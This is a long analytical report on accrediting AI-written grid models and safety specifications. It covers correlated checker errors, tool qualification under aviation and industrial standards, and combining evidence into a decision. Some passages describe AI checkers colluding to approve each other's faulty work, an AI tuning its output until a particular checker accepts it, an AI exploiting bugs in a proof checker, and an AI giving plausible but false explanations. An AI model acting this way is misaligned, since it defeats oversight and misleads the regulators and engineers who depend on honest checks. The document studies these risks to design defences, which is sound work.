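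When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The comparison slightly overstates the models' errors, because Kohli deliberately included sentences that people read in different ways, and some of the "errors" were reasonable minority readings. But people also read requests for safety specifications in different ways, and the authority needs the reading intended by those who made the request.

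Judges that work differently can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The expected rate was 50.3% if errors were independent. One possible cause is that the human raters followed conventions that the judges never saw. An operator's staff will also have conventions that nobody wrote into the request, and no AI reviewer will know them.

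### Choosing a checker from another family

The obvious remedy is to pair models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 freely downloadable models from five families. They gave each model true and false claims and used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to detect whether the model represented each claim as true or false.

With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type of probe, errors were again less correlated between models from different families, but those models both accepted a slightly larger share of false claims (8.9% against 8.4%).

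This follows from the formula, because these readers were wrong about a fifth of the time, so about half of the overlap would have occurred by chance even with independent errors. Accuracy mattered more than model family. Reading the models' verdicts with probes instead of from their text output cut joint acceptance from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate.

This result may not hold for very accurate checkers. If two checkers each had a 1% error rate, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce their joint errors by about 27%, because chance would account for very little of the overlap. The operator should therefore choose accurate checkers first and, among those, prefer ones from different families.

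### Finding shared errors without an answer key

All these studies needed the right answers, which an authority usually lacks. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that works without them. The tester asks each checker separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Exactly one is true, so if two checkers both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the tester doesn't need to know which one it is. Their rate of shared error is at least the rate at which this happens.

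Suppose two checkers both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, and the test finds the error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, and the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. Nobody can tell this "shared flip" from a correct verdict by the answers alone.

After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the errors shared by two models' text outputs, depending on the dataset; for probes, the range was 5% to 77%. A system trained to answer consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the test will miss nearly all its shared errors. The test can therefore expose unreliable checkers, but two checkers may pass it and still be unreliable.

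For the grid, a tester could ask whether a block of 200 flats with one billing account counts as one customer, and then whether it counts as 200. Two checkers that both equate customers with accounts will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so they will pass the test even though both are wrong about 199 households.

### Comparing separately written specifications

The operator can get more from several models by having each write its own specification than by having them all review the same one. A reviewer can approve a faulty clause just by overlooking the fault, but two separately written specifications will contain the same fault only if both models make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, comparing the specifications will reveal a difference. Knight and Leveson mention an early project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that compared two formal specifications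 mathematically before anyone wrote the software.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built a modern version called VERIMED. A language model translates each safety requirement into logic five times, and a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas) looks for a case that one translation allows and another forbids. They tried it on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, and 12 produced translations with different meanings. One requirement gave a temperature range of 33°C to 40°C for the dialysis fluid, and the solver found that some translations allowed exactly 33°C while others did not. The model then rewrote the sentence until all five translations agreed, and the user reviewed the result. All 12 requirements reached agreement.

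This is a good use of an engineer's time, because answering a question about 33°C is much easier than reviewing 64 formulas. But agreement on the rewritten sentence shows only that the sentence is now clear. The model chose one of the readings, and the engineer may accept it without considering the alternative. An authority should have the engineer answer the question about 33°C before the model rewrites anything.

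The other 52 requirements are more worrying. All five translations came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using one list of 85 variables. Their agreement shows that this model interprets the requirement consistently, but an engineer might interpret it differently. Hall and Eiers point out that a model tends to resolve an ambiguity with the reading most common in its training data. Using models from several companies would reveal more differences, but those models were trained on much of the same text and may default to the same reading.

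Suppose the operator gives three companies' models the request "customers must not lose power except briefly". One model counts a three-minute cut as a failure and the others do not. The solver finds the difference, and the operator decides which reading is right. But all three models may take "customer" to mean a billing account, if that is the usual meaning in their training data. The solver then finds no difference, and nobody asks whether a block of flats with one account should count as one customer. All three will probably also leave out a hospital that the request did not mention.

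Developers of similar systems acknowledge this gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a check that compares a formal policy with a model's reading of the written policy, and notes that the check finds no disagreement when both contain the same misreading of a condition. *HyperLogic* (2026) used separate translations by two models, along with human review, for a set of logic problems, but warns that shared misinterpretations may remain.

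A majority vote among the specifications would make matters worse. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, lists voting among candidate translations as a common method but describes checking their meaning as an open challenge. If one model out of three had counted the 200 households separately, a vote would have discarded the only faithful definition. Every difference should therefore go to a person, even when only one model in nine disagrees.

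### Comparing separately written world models

World models are harder to compare because two authors will rarely divide a grid into the same parts. The operator could give every AI system the same list of quantities to model, as Hall and Eiers did with their 85 variables. This makes comparison easy, but the list becomes another source of shared error. If it has no entry for gas pipelines, no system will model them.

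Engineers can instead compare predictions by running the same dispatch controller in two world models and searching for situations where the forecasts differ. This would reveal the disagreement about discharging all 300 batteries at once, which ten years of records could not, and engineers could settle it before the controller acted.

As a rough illustration, suppose two systems separately write 20,000 definitions that can be matched up, with 1% wrong in each version and a correlation of 0.3 between the errors. Both versions would then be wrong on about 61 definitions. If 60% of those contain the same mistake, the rate at which models chose matching wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues, the comparison would miss about 37 faults, compared with 200 faults in one version alone. The true number might be lower, because a definition can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer.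 It might also be higher, because both systems are almost certain to share the most dangerous faults, such as leaving out a pipeline that none of the documents mentions.

If the two versions differed on 2,000 definitions and each difference took half an hour to resolve, the experts would need 1,000 hours instead of 20,000. Reviewing only the differences would miss the 37 remaining faults, so the experts should also read a random sample of the definitions on which the systems agreed.

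### What real diversity would need

Superficial differences between versions do little to prevent shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which one person wrote three specifications in three specification languages, and remark that the "independence was syntactic only". In the 2026 repetition, using three programming languages did not prevent the circle mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults from the original experiment and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not do much to reduce correlated failures.

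Different training data would probably help, but the operator can't easily arrange it. Companies train on much of the same public text and rarely publish a full list of what they used. The operator could at least avoid pairing closely related models, such as two built on the same base model.

Checking an AI's work with a conventional program is easier to arrange than checking it with an independently trained model. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks an AI's translation of a sentence into logic against readings that a grammar program derives by fixed rules. The program isn't trained on data, so it should not share the AI's tendency to default to certain readings. But the check accepts a translation that matches any of the derived readings, even one the speaker didn't intend. The program also has no information about the subject of the sentence, such as how hospitals work.

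People are still a valuable source of diversity in cross-checking. Almeida and colleagues paired human-written programs from before the era of AI coding with AI-written ones, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. For one task, they used programs that failed on average once in 100,000 cases. Pairing two AI-written programs reduced failures 119-fold, pairing two human-written ones 212-fold, and pairing one of each 407-fold. Independent failures would have given a 100,000-fold reduction, so even the mixed pairs failed together about 250 times as often as independence predicts. On another task, some mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, because cases that many people got wrong were easy for the AI. Engineers who work with an AI assistant all day may add less diversity.

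A different formalism helps if it makes the author think about the problem differently, which translating one set of rules into a second notation would not do. One system could write rules about power cuts, while another judges descriptions of several hundred evenings without seeing any rules. If the rules and the judgments conflict on an evening when a block of flats lost power, the operator learns that the definition of a customer needs attention.

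For a world model, the most promising approach is to give the AI systems different evidence. One could read a power grid's manuals and network diagrams, and another could use only its fault records. If the documents omit a pipeline that six power stations share, the second system might still find from the records that those stations tend to fail on the same evenings. It will have other weaknesses, such as having no data on equipment that has not yet failed, but the first system may not share them.

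### Models that coordinate

All these measurements concern unintentional mistakes. AI systems might also approve each other's faulty work on purpose, for example because their training gave them similar goals that a strict authority would obstruct. Goel and colleagues mention that similar models could more easily cooperate or scheme with each other.

The formula would then underestimate the chance that both checkers accept a fault. Its error rates come from tests, and two checkers that each missed 5% of faults in a test could both approve every fault that served a shared aim. Even the upper limit on joint acceptance, the better checker's measured error rate, would no longer hold. Planting random faults would not reveal the problem, because approving those faults would not serve the shared aim.

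The operator can make coordination harder by preventing the systems from communicating and by hiding which system wrote what. Neither measure is enough if two systems can each infer that approval would serve both their goals. Comparing separately written specifications is safer than asking for verdicts, because two systems can collude on a verdict simply by both approving, but to get a flaw past the comparison they would have to choose the same flaw and express it in equivalent terms without communicating.

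A milder form of dependence can arise without bad intentions. If an AI author revises its model until a particular checker accepts it, any remaining faults will be ones that checker misses. The checker's error rate on ordinary faults is then a poor guide to how well it judges the final version. The authority should keep at least one checker that the author has never worked with, and use it only at the end.

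### How far the premise holds

The second premise is too strong, because AI reviewers do find faults that the author missed, and three programs outvoted most of the unusual mistakes that one program made. But the argument against accreditation depends only on the weaker claim that agreement among AI systems cannot replace independent approval, and the evidence supports that claim well. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, a second reader exposed only about 40% of the better reader's mistakes.

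As with human reviewers, an authority can plant faults and count how many get past both checkers. It should not calculate this number from their separate error rates. If none of 300 planted faults gets past both, the authority can be 95% confident that at most 1% of faults of that kind would. To support a limit of one in a million with the same confidence, it would need about three million planted faults.

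Another model is least likely to catch a misreading of the original request, because every model starts from the same words. Experts could usefully spend the time that cross-checking saves consulting the people the request is about. A hospital's engineer or the manager of a block of flats may need only a few minutes to notice that the specification has left them out.

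## Whether tool qualification can apply to an AI author

If an authority had good evidence that the AI author was reliable, it could rely much less on reviewers, cross-checks and tests. Engineers already rely on some software this way. For example, nobody reads all the processor instructions that a compiler produces from a program. Tool qualification is the evidence that safety standards require before engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it in full. The fourth premise of the case against accreditation is that nobody can supply such evidence for an AI that writes world models or specifications.

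### How much evidence a tool needs

DO-178C sets out how to develop aircraft software, and DO-330 covers the tools used in that work. ISO 26262 covers cars, and IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems that many industries have adapted. Under all of them, the evidence a tool needs depends on what its errors could cause and whether a later step would catch them.

| Standard | What could an error do? | Would a later step catch it? | Levels |
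|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Put a fault into the software or only hide one; the severity of a failure also counts | A tool needs no qualification if engineers verify its output in full | TQL-5 (least evidence) to TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262 | Break a safety requirement, or not | Engineers rate their confidence that other steps would prevent or detect the error | TCL1 (no qualification) to TCL3 |
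| IEC 61508 | Enter the running software, hide a fault, or neither | Engineers assess how far they rely on the tool and add safeguards | T1 (least concern) to T3 |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives compilers and code generators as examples of tools that can put errors into aircraft software. A code generator for flight controls needs TQL-1 if engineers rely on its output without checking it. A testing tool can only miss errors that are already there, so it never needs a level stricter than TQL-4.

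An authority should put an AI that writes the grid model in the most demanding category, although a literal reading of these rules might allow a less demanding one. On that reading, the model is used only in a proof about the dispatch controller and never runs on the grid, so a mistake in it could hide a fault in the controller but not create one. However, the controller's designers will probably also optimise the controller inside the model, and the model's mistakes would then affect what the controller does. The proof is also the main reason for letting the controller act.

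Even the most demanding category doesn't yield an error rate. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the new IEC 61508 software standard, states that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or development rather than worn-out parts. Developers may still claim a target failure rate if they have met all the requirements, which the committee based on practical experience in industry. Engineers have decades of experience with compilers but almost none with AI-written world models, so there is much less experience to support this convention when the author is an AI.

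The draft also limits how low a failure rate anyone may claim. For a single, relatively complex system in continuous use, the lowest permitted target is one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about nine in a million per year. The grid operator's figure of one in a million is about nine times stricter.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists common objections to qualifying AI tools: their output is probabilistic, and it is unclear how developers trained them, how often they err and whether anyone can explain their decisions. Qualification normally relies on a statement of what the tool should do, repeatable behaviour, a fixed version, a known development history and tests that represent the tool's use. A general-purpose model seems to lack all five, but some are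 easier to supply than others.

A stated purpose is one of the harder requirements to meet. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program verifier of that name, describes what the verifier's developers would need for DO-330: a document stating the tool's intended behaviour and limits, a plan for verifying the tool, a process for resolving faults, and controls to ensure engineers use the qualified version. A verifier's intended behaviour is fairly easy to write down, but "Write an accurate model of the grid" is useless as a tool requirement, because testers would need an accurate model to compare the result with. The operator could state narrower requirements, such as that every component in the network database must appear in the model and every figure must cite a source. An AI could meet both and still leave out the shared gas pipeline, which isn't in the database.

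Repeatability depends mostly on settings. A language model's output varies mainly because software picks each next word partly at random. The operator can freeze the model, always take the most probable word, and run it on fixed hardware, so that investigators can reproduce a fault and study it. Servers that process several requests together may still round numbers differently between runs, which occasionally changes a word. But as Tan writes in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), "repeatability is not validation". A frozen model that wrongly defines a customer as a billing account will repeat the error every time.

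An authority should care more about whether similar inputs lead to similar outputs. A compiler treats two variables alike whatever their names are, but a language model may write a different definition after somebody renames a substation. If the authority accredits one finished grid model, it may not need a repeatable author, because the file it examined stays the same even if the AI would write a different one on a second attempt.

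Keeping the version fixed is possible but has drawbacks. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that requalifying each new version of a tool is slow and expensive, while language models advance quickly. *ESBMC* describes the same difficulty for a conventional tool under active development. Engineers often deal with it by using an old version for years. The grid operator could do this too if it obtained a copy of the model or a contract that kept the version available. It would also have to freeze the instructions, search tools and reference documents that the AI uses. However, the qualified model may soon make more mistakes than newer, unqualified ones.

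The development history is harder to obtain, and it would reveal less than it does for ordinary software. Somebody wrote each rule in a compiler for a reason, but nobody wrote the rule that determines what "customer" means in a language model. For machine learning inside aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to justify the training data instead. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog's summary of the agency's latest concept paper, they have to show that the data are correct, complete and representative. Developers may be able to show this for photographs of runways, but it is hard to imagine anyone showing it for the text used to train general-purpose models.

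Engineers can qualify some tools without this history. ISO 26262 allows evidence from earlier use of a tool or from testing it. For the most dangerous functions, though, it recommends testing or development under a safety standard more strongly than past use. The IEC draft has a separate route for commercial off-the-shelf tools and a clause on usage history. If the developer won't or can't explain how the model came to work as it does, qualification depends almost entirely on the tests.

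Tests are much more informative for a compiler than for an AI author. Compiler testers run thousands of small programs with known results. Because the compiler applies the same rules to every line of a large program, success on small programs is good evidence about large ones. An AI that has written a thousand short definitions correctly may still fail at a grid model, because much of the difficulty is in how the parts depend on one another. Researchers can answer ELISA's question about error rates for short programming tasks, but not for a model of the whole grid, which has no known correct answer to check against. Testers can at least make tests harder for the AI to recognise by mixing old jobs with known answers into its ordinary work.

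### Verifying the output instead

The usual way to avoid these problems is to leave the AI unqualified and check its output. EASA (2026) described this approach in a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

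Proofs fit this rule very well. Engineers qualify the proof checker instead of the AI. The checker is a far better candidate because its purpose can be stated in one sentence (accept only valid proofs), its code can be short, and it rarely needs to change. AI-written code also fits if someone has already written a faithful formal specification for it, because the AI can supply a proof that the code meets the specification.

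The checker does need stronger evidence than usual. Engineers can normally assume that a conventional code generator's mistakes are accidents, which will rarely coincide with a bug in the checker. An AI that tries millions of proofs until one passes may find such a bug because it is searching for something the checker will accept. The AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that got past two proof checkers in July 2026 suggests that this is a practical concern.

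Tan applied the approach to the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. Tan divided the work into 17 units and decided for each whether an AI should take part and how to accept the result. An AI wrote the program that defined the spar's shape, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses. The values were favourable, but Tan had decided in advance to require evidence that a finer calculation would give much the same answer. That evidence was insufficient, so the result went to an engineer instead of counting as a pass.

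Tan designed and ran this single case, and does not claim that it establishes the spar's safety. It illustrates why an authority should fix its criteria before the AI starts work. Otherwise, a good-looking stress value might have persuaded somebody that the missing evidence didn't matter.

Verification works less well at the top of the chain, where there is no earlier formal requirement to check against. Suppose the grid operator wants a qualified checker to confirm that the AI has defined "customer" correctly. Somebody first has to give the checker a formal rule for what counts as a customer, and that rule is the definition the operator wanted to check. Tan calls approval of such a rule "a recorded act, not a proof of its fidelity", and adds that competent experts may legitimately disagree about whether a result meets a requirement. When they do, there is no single right answer for a checker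 to enforce.

A world model is only slightly easier to verify. A program can confirm that energy balances and that the model includes every transformer in the database, but not that the database lists everything important. This verification is independent but not full, so it does not qualify for EASA's exemption, which requires both.

Still, checkers can greatly reduce how much people have to validate. Once the operator has validated a specification for the whole region, an AI could write one for each of 400 substations and prove that together they imply the regional one. The AI could also simplify an accredited world model to make proofs faster, provided it proved that the simplified version allows every behavior the original allows. If a checker verified these proofs, people would have to validate only the regional specification and the original model.

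### How engineers validate one another's requirements

Aviation authorities expect developers to validate the requirements that engineers write by hand, but they don't put the engineers through tool qualification. Reviewers look for errors, contradictions and untestable statements, and they trace each requirement to a higher one. If a requirement doesn't follow from a higher one, engineers label it "derived" and safety specialists examine its effects. Engineers also try out requirements in simulators and compare them with experience from similar aircraft.

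The rule about derived requirements would suit an AI author. "A customer is a billing account" is a derived requirement, because the operator didn't mention accounts in the request. If the AI has to attach a source to every clause, a simple program can list the clauses that have none, and human reviewers can start with those. The AI might attach a source that doesn't support the clause, so reviewers would still have to read the sources.

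These methods are fallible even when people write the requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. Its software had met its requirements, but the requirements did not suit that landing. The software held back some of the braking systems until sensors indicated that the aircraft was firmly on the ground, to prevent them from operating in flight. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, one main landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other, and the braking started late.

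There is a reasonable case for treating AI authors like human ones. Tan argues that AI changes who or what produces an engineering document, but that we still need evidence about the document. If that evidence would be good enough for a human author's document, it is odd to reject the same document because an AI wrote it.

Review has never been the only safeguard against faults, because the skill of human authors has also limited them. If an AI-written model starts with 200 faults and reviewers miss 15% of them, 30 remain. The same reviewers would leave only 3 in a model by experienced grid engineers that started with 20. An AI might instead make fewer mistakes than the engineers. An authority would have to measure how many it makes, because review that works well enough for human authors may not work well enough for an AI.

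Reviewers can also ask a human author why the model contains no pipeline. An AI will answer too, but it may give a plausible reason that had no part in the omission. Reviewers have time to think when an engineer writes a few dozen requirements a week, but an AI can produce thousands in an afternoon.

Responsibility is another difference. In its AI safety roadmap, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, advises people to treat AI "as a tool, not a human" and to assign responsibility clearly. A named engineer could adopt each AI-written requirement as their own. This would make it clear who must answer for a mistake, but the engineer may adopt a requirement without really examining it. Tan cites research in which both experts and novices relied too much on automated advice, and training alone did not prevent this. Tan also cites a study in which an AI's explanations made people more likely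 to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right.

ELISA concludes that until the qualification standard changes, "we need a human in the loop". EASA warns that adding a human is not enough by itself. Both are right, but EASA's warning matters more for a grid model, because the human might have 20,000 definitions to approve.

### Rules for AI in products and AI that helps make them

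Most new safety standards for AI concern AI inside a product, such as a neural network that recognises runways. An AI that writes a world model helps make a product and may never run in it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, separates the two with "usage levels". Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, and level B covers AI that developers use only while building one. The grid AI would fall under B1, the part of level B for functions that can make decisions automatically.

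The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for class II. For class III, the report says no known methods reduce the risk enough, whether the technology is in a product or a development tool. It says deep learning models will probably fall mostly into class II or III. A general-purpose model that writes whole world models probably belongs in class III for now, while one with a narrow, testable task might qualify for class II.

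Aviation's main standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, won't fill the gap because it covers AI in the product. The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe their joint standard as guidelines for aeronautical systems and equipment "implemented with machine learning". They had hoped to publish it in June 2026, but a second set of workshop slides, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), puts publication at the end of that year. EUROCAE expects to add supporting information in mid-2027.

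Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools" separately from the rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rulemaking began with a proposal on supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA intends to add generative AI later. EASA's clearest statement about an AI author is therefore the passage on full and independent verification, which comes from a non-binding discussion paper.

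The FAA formally recognised DO-330 in 2017, and its roadmap calls for introducing AI within existing aviation safety requirements. This suggests that the ordinary tool rules would apply to an AI development tool. DO-330 dates from 2011 and was not written with language models in mind, so an applicant would still have to deal with all the difficulties of a general-purpose model.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, states that it offers no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. Its chapter on confidence in tools covers the software developers use to build and train an AI model for a car. ISO matches the document's guidance to usage levels A and C, but not B. Level C covers AI that affects a safety function only indirectly. A revision is planned.

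The new edition of IEC 61508 should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. On AI, the 2025 draft only refers readers to outside guidance. But it refines the rules for "off-line support tools", which developers use while building a system, and adds a mandatory annex on establishing confidence in them. The annex covers classifying a tool in its context of use, controlling its version and learning from its past use. An AI author is an off-line tool in the ordinary sense of the words, so these rules could affect it more than anything in the standard about AI.

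The most relevant draft is ISO/IEC 22440, a successor to TR 5469. The scope of its guidance part includes using AI to design and develop safety-related functions, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and ELISA's slides mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard was still a draft in 2026. If the final version keeps the appendix, regulators will have a common scheme for sorting AI tools by risk, but classifying a tool doesn't supply the missing evidence for any particular model.

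### Tasks narrow enough to qualify

The fourth premise is true of an AI that writes a whole world model or a top-level specification, at least with current methods, but it is too strong for smaller tasks. For example, an AI might only have to read manufacturers' manuals and fill in a standard definition for each transformer. The operator can state exactly what a correct definition contains, engineers can work out the right answers for a test set, and future manuals will resemble past ones. Tan lists this sort of evidence as one way to accept AI output, under similar conditions: a recurring type of task, a fixed version of the AI and trusted reference answers.

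To be 95% confident that the AI gets at most one definition in 10,000 wrong, the authority would have to test it on 30,000 randomly chosen definitions and find no mistakes. If two engineers each spend half an hour on every reference answer, the test takes 30,000 hours, more than the 20,000 hours needed to review every definition in the grid model twice. An AI that gets one in 10,000 wrong would have only a 5% chance of passing, so the operator would need a considerably more accurate one to make the attempt worthwhile.

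The test could still save time overall because the grid keeps changing. If the operator revises 400 definitions of this kind every week and would otherwise spend 400 hours reviewing them, it will recover the time spent on the test in 75 weeks. By then the developer may have withdrawn the AI model. A target of one mistake in 1,000 needs only 3,000 test definitions and shortens the recovery time to about eight weeks, but it allows as many as 20 expected faults in a grid model with 20,000 definitions.

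For many tasks this regular, it is better to have the AI write an ordinary program. If the transformer data are already in a database, for example, the program can convert each entry into a definition. Engineers can read the program, prove things about it and qualify it under existing rules, and they don't need the AI again until the database format changes. Qualifying the AI itself makes most sense for work that is too untidy for an ordinary program but repetitive enough to test, such as reading scanned manuals. Deciding whether a gas pipeline belongs in the model is different, because it depends on the particular grid and there is no set of correct answers to test the AI against.

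## Combining the checks into one accreditation decision

An authority that cannot qualify the AI author has to base its decision on several imperfect checks of what the AI wrote. Safety engineers often face this problem and use a multi-legged argument, in which separate lines of evidence support the same claim. For the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, for example, one leg was evidence about the quality of the development process, and the other was examinations and tests of the finished program.

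### How much a second line of evidence adds

Each leg combines evidence with assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of a safety system that handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests are independent and resemble real operation. If there is a 1% chance that this assumption is false, total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the original 1% but not the 1% from the assumption.

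Suppose the grid regulator wants to know whether the AI-written model misses at most 1 in 200 of the evenings on which a power line would overload. In the first check, engineers replay 600 such evenings from the grid's records, and the model predicts every overload. In the second, they simulate 600 more with the software they already use, and the model agrees with the software each time. Say each check leaves 5% doubt that the model meets the limit. If the two checks were independent, the regulator could multiply the doubts and get 0.25%.

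However, both legs use weather and demand from the last ten years, so both assume that next winter will resemble those years. If the regulator puts the chance that this is false at 1%, the doubt is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0125

or about 1.25%, five times the figure from multiplication. This calculation cautiously counts the claim as false whenever the assumption is false. The claim might still be true in that case, but neither leg would give a reason to believe it. Adding more legs that rest on the same assumption soon stops helping:

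| Number of legs | Doubt with no shared assumption | Doubt with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 1.0006% |

Doubt stays above 1% however many legs the regulator adds that need this assumption. A much weaker leg that does not need it reduces doubt more. Suppose engineers also test the model on invented evenings unlike any on record, and this test alone leaves 20% doubt. Adding this leg to the first two reduces total doubt from 1.25% to 0.25%, whereas adding a third strong leg based on the old records reduces it only to 1.01%.

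These figures still assume that the legs share no other weakness. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) multiplies doubts only when the legs are independent, and then multiplies the resulting confidence by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse enough. In its example, testing leaves 5% doubt and automated code analysis leaves 10%, so together they give 99.5% confidence. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are diverse, the result falls to 89.5%, less than the 95% from testing alone. An assessor who has no idea how the legs' errors overlap should claim only the confidence that the better leg provides.

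Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied combining a proof with a set of tests, which is closer to guaranteed safe AI. The proof and the tests are not independent, because people who misunderstand what a program should do may write both a faulty specification and a faulty standard for judging the tests. In one of their examples, each alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%, more than the 1.4% given by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

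In another example, adding a successful proof to successful tests reduced confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The hypothetical expert was almost certain that the specification was correct, but thought the program had only about a 1% chance of being flawless. A flawed program would almost certainly have failed verification against a correct specification, but a faulty specification would have accepted any program. The proof therefore raised the expert's doubt about the specification from 0.04% to nearly 4%. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of the numbers are extreme, but the reasoning applies to AI-written specifications. If an AI quickly proves that a controller is safe when engineers expected it to have faults, the engineers should check whether the specification is vacuous.

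All these probabilities are judgments, and experts can be overconfident even when many of them check one another. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study that found that physicists around the world overstated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century.

### From doubt to risk

Multiple lines of evidence, or legs, reduce doubt when they support the same claim. A guarantee for the grid also needs four different claims to all be true: the proof is sound, the specification is faithful, the model covers what the grid can do, and the installed controller is the one in the proof. Doubts about these claims add up, so 1.25% doubt about each leaves about 5% doubt about the guarantee.

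Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, encountered this problem in a small part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, so 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each. They suspect such high confidence would be very hard to achieve for judgments about uncertain future events, but leave open whether several diverse arguments for each claim could help.

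Doubt about a claim also changes the risk people face, so Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that nobody can assess risk properly without saying how confident they are in the claim. Suppose the regulator is 95% confident that the annual probability of a forced power cut is at most one in a million, and thinks it would be one in 100 if that claim were false. The 5% doubt alone contributes a risk of one in 2,000 per year, 500 times the claimed figure. To keep this contribution to one in a million, the regulator would have to reduce total doubt to one in 10,000, which is impossible if even one shared assumption has a 1% chance of being false.

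### What the accreditation file contains

The regulator needs to record the evidence and the decision so that others can examine them. The US Department of Defense's templates, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), divide the record into four documents. An accreditation plan sets the criteria, a second plan sets out the checks, a report gives their results and any unresolved issues, and a final report covers the accreditation. Different groups normally write these at different times. The grid regulator should publish its criteria before anyone sees the results.

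DoD's current minimum list for the record includes the criteria, the checks and the limitations. It does not ask who or what wrote each part of a model, for a figure for the remaining doubt, or for conditions under which the authority would withdraw its acceptance. A file for an AI-built model should have all three. If the operator wanted to use the model only to warn staff about overloads, the file might look like this:

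| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intended use and exclusions | Warning operators of line overloads in the next day's schedule, between −10°C and 35°C. Not for automatic dispatch, claims about forced power cuts, or schedules that discharge more than a third of the batteries at once |
| Exact versions | Model 3.2, network data from 1 March, the specification of an overload, and the proof checkers |
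| Authorship | The AI system and version that wrote each definition, the instructions and documents it used, and the engineer who approved or changed the result |
| Assumptions | "Next winter will resemble the last ten." "All six gas power stations depend on one pipeline, which can freeze." "The meters on the main lines are accurate to within 1%." |
| Results of checks | No missed overload in either set of 600 evenings. Reviewers found 85% of planted errors and 40% of planted omissions. Engineers resolved all 2,000 differences from a second AI-written model |
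| Remaining doubt | 1.25% that the model misses more than 1 in 200 overloads, mostly because next winter may be different |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A meter reading that the model rules out, a checker bug that affects a proof in use, staff missing more than one in ten planted errors in monthly drills, or 12 months without renewal |

If someone discovers that an AI system misread a manufacturer's manual, engineers can use the authorship entry to find every other definition it wrote from that manual. The file should also include checks that the model failed, since a developer could otherwise run 20 tests and submit only the best two.

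If the regulator had set a limit of 5% doubt for advice to operators, it would accept the model for this use. If the model misses an overload, staff still have their old software, and independent relays can disconnect the line. The drills are necessary because staff who approve everything provide no protection. If they stop noticing planted errors, the model is in practice controlling the grid, a use the regulator has not accepted.

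The regulator would refuse the same model for autonomous control. Even a total doubt of 5% would make the one-in-a-million figure indefensible, and the true doubt is probably larger, because reviewers missed more than half of the planted omissions and nobody has seen what happens when 300 batteries discharge together. The regulator should also state what would change the decision, such as a limiter on the batteries, staged experiments, or a less ambitious claim. If the public accepted a risk of one in 1,000 per year, a well-supported total risk of one in 2,000 would be good enough.

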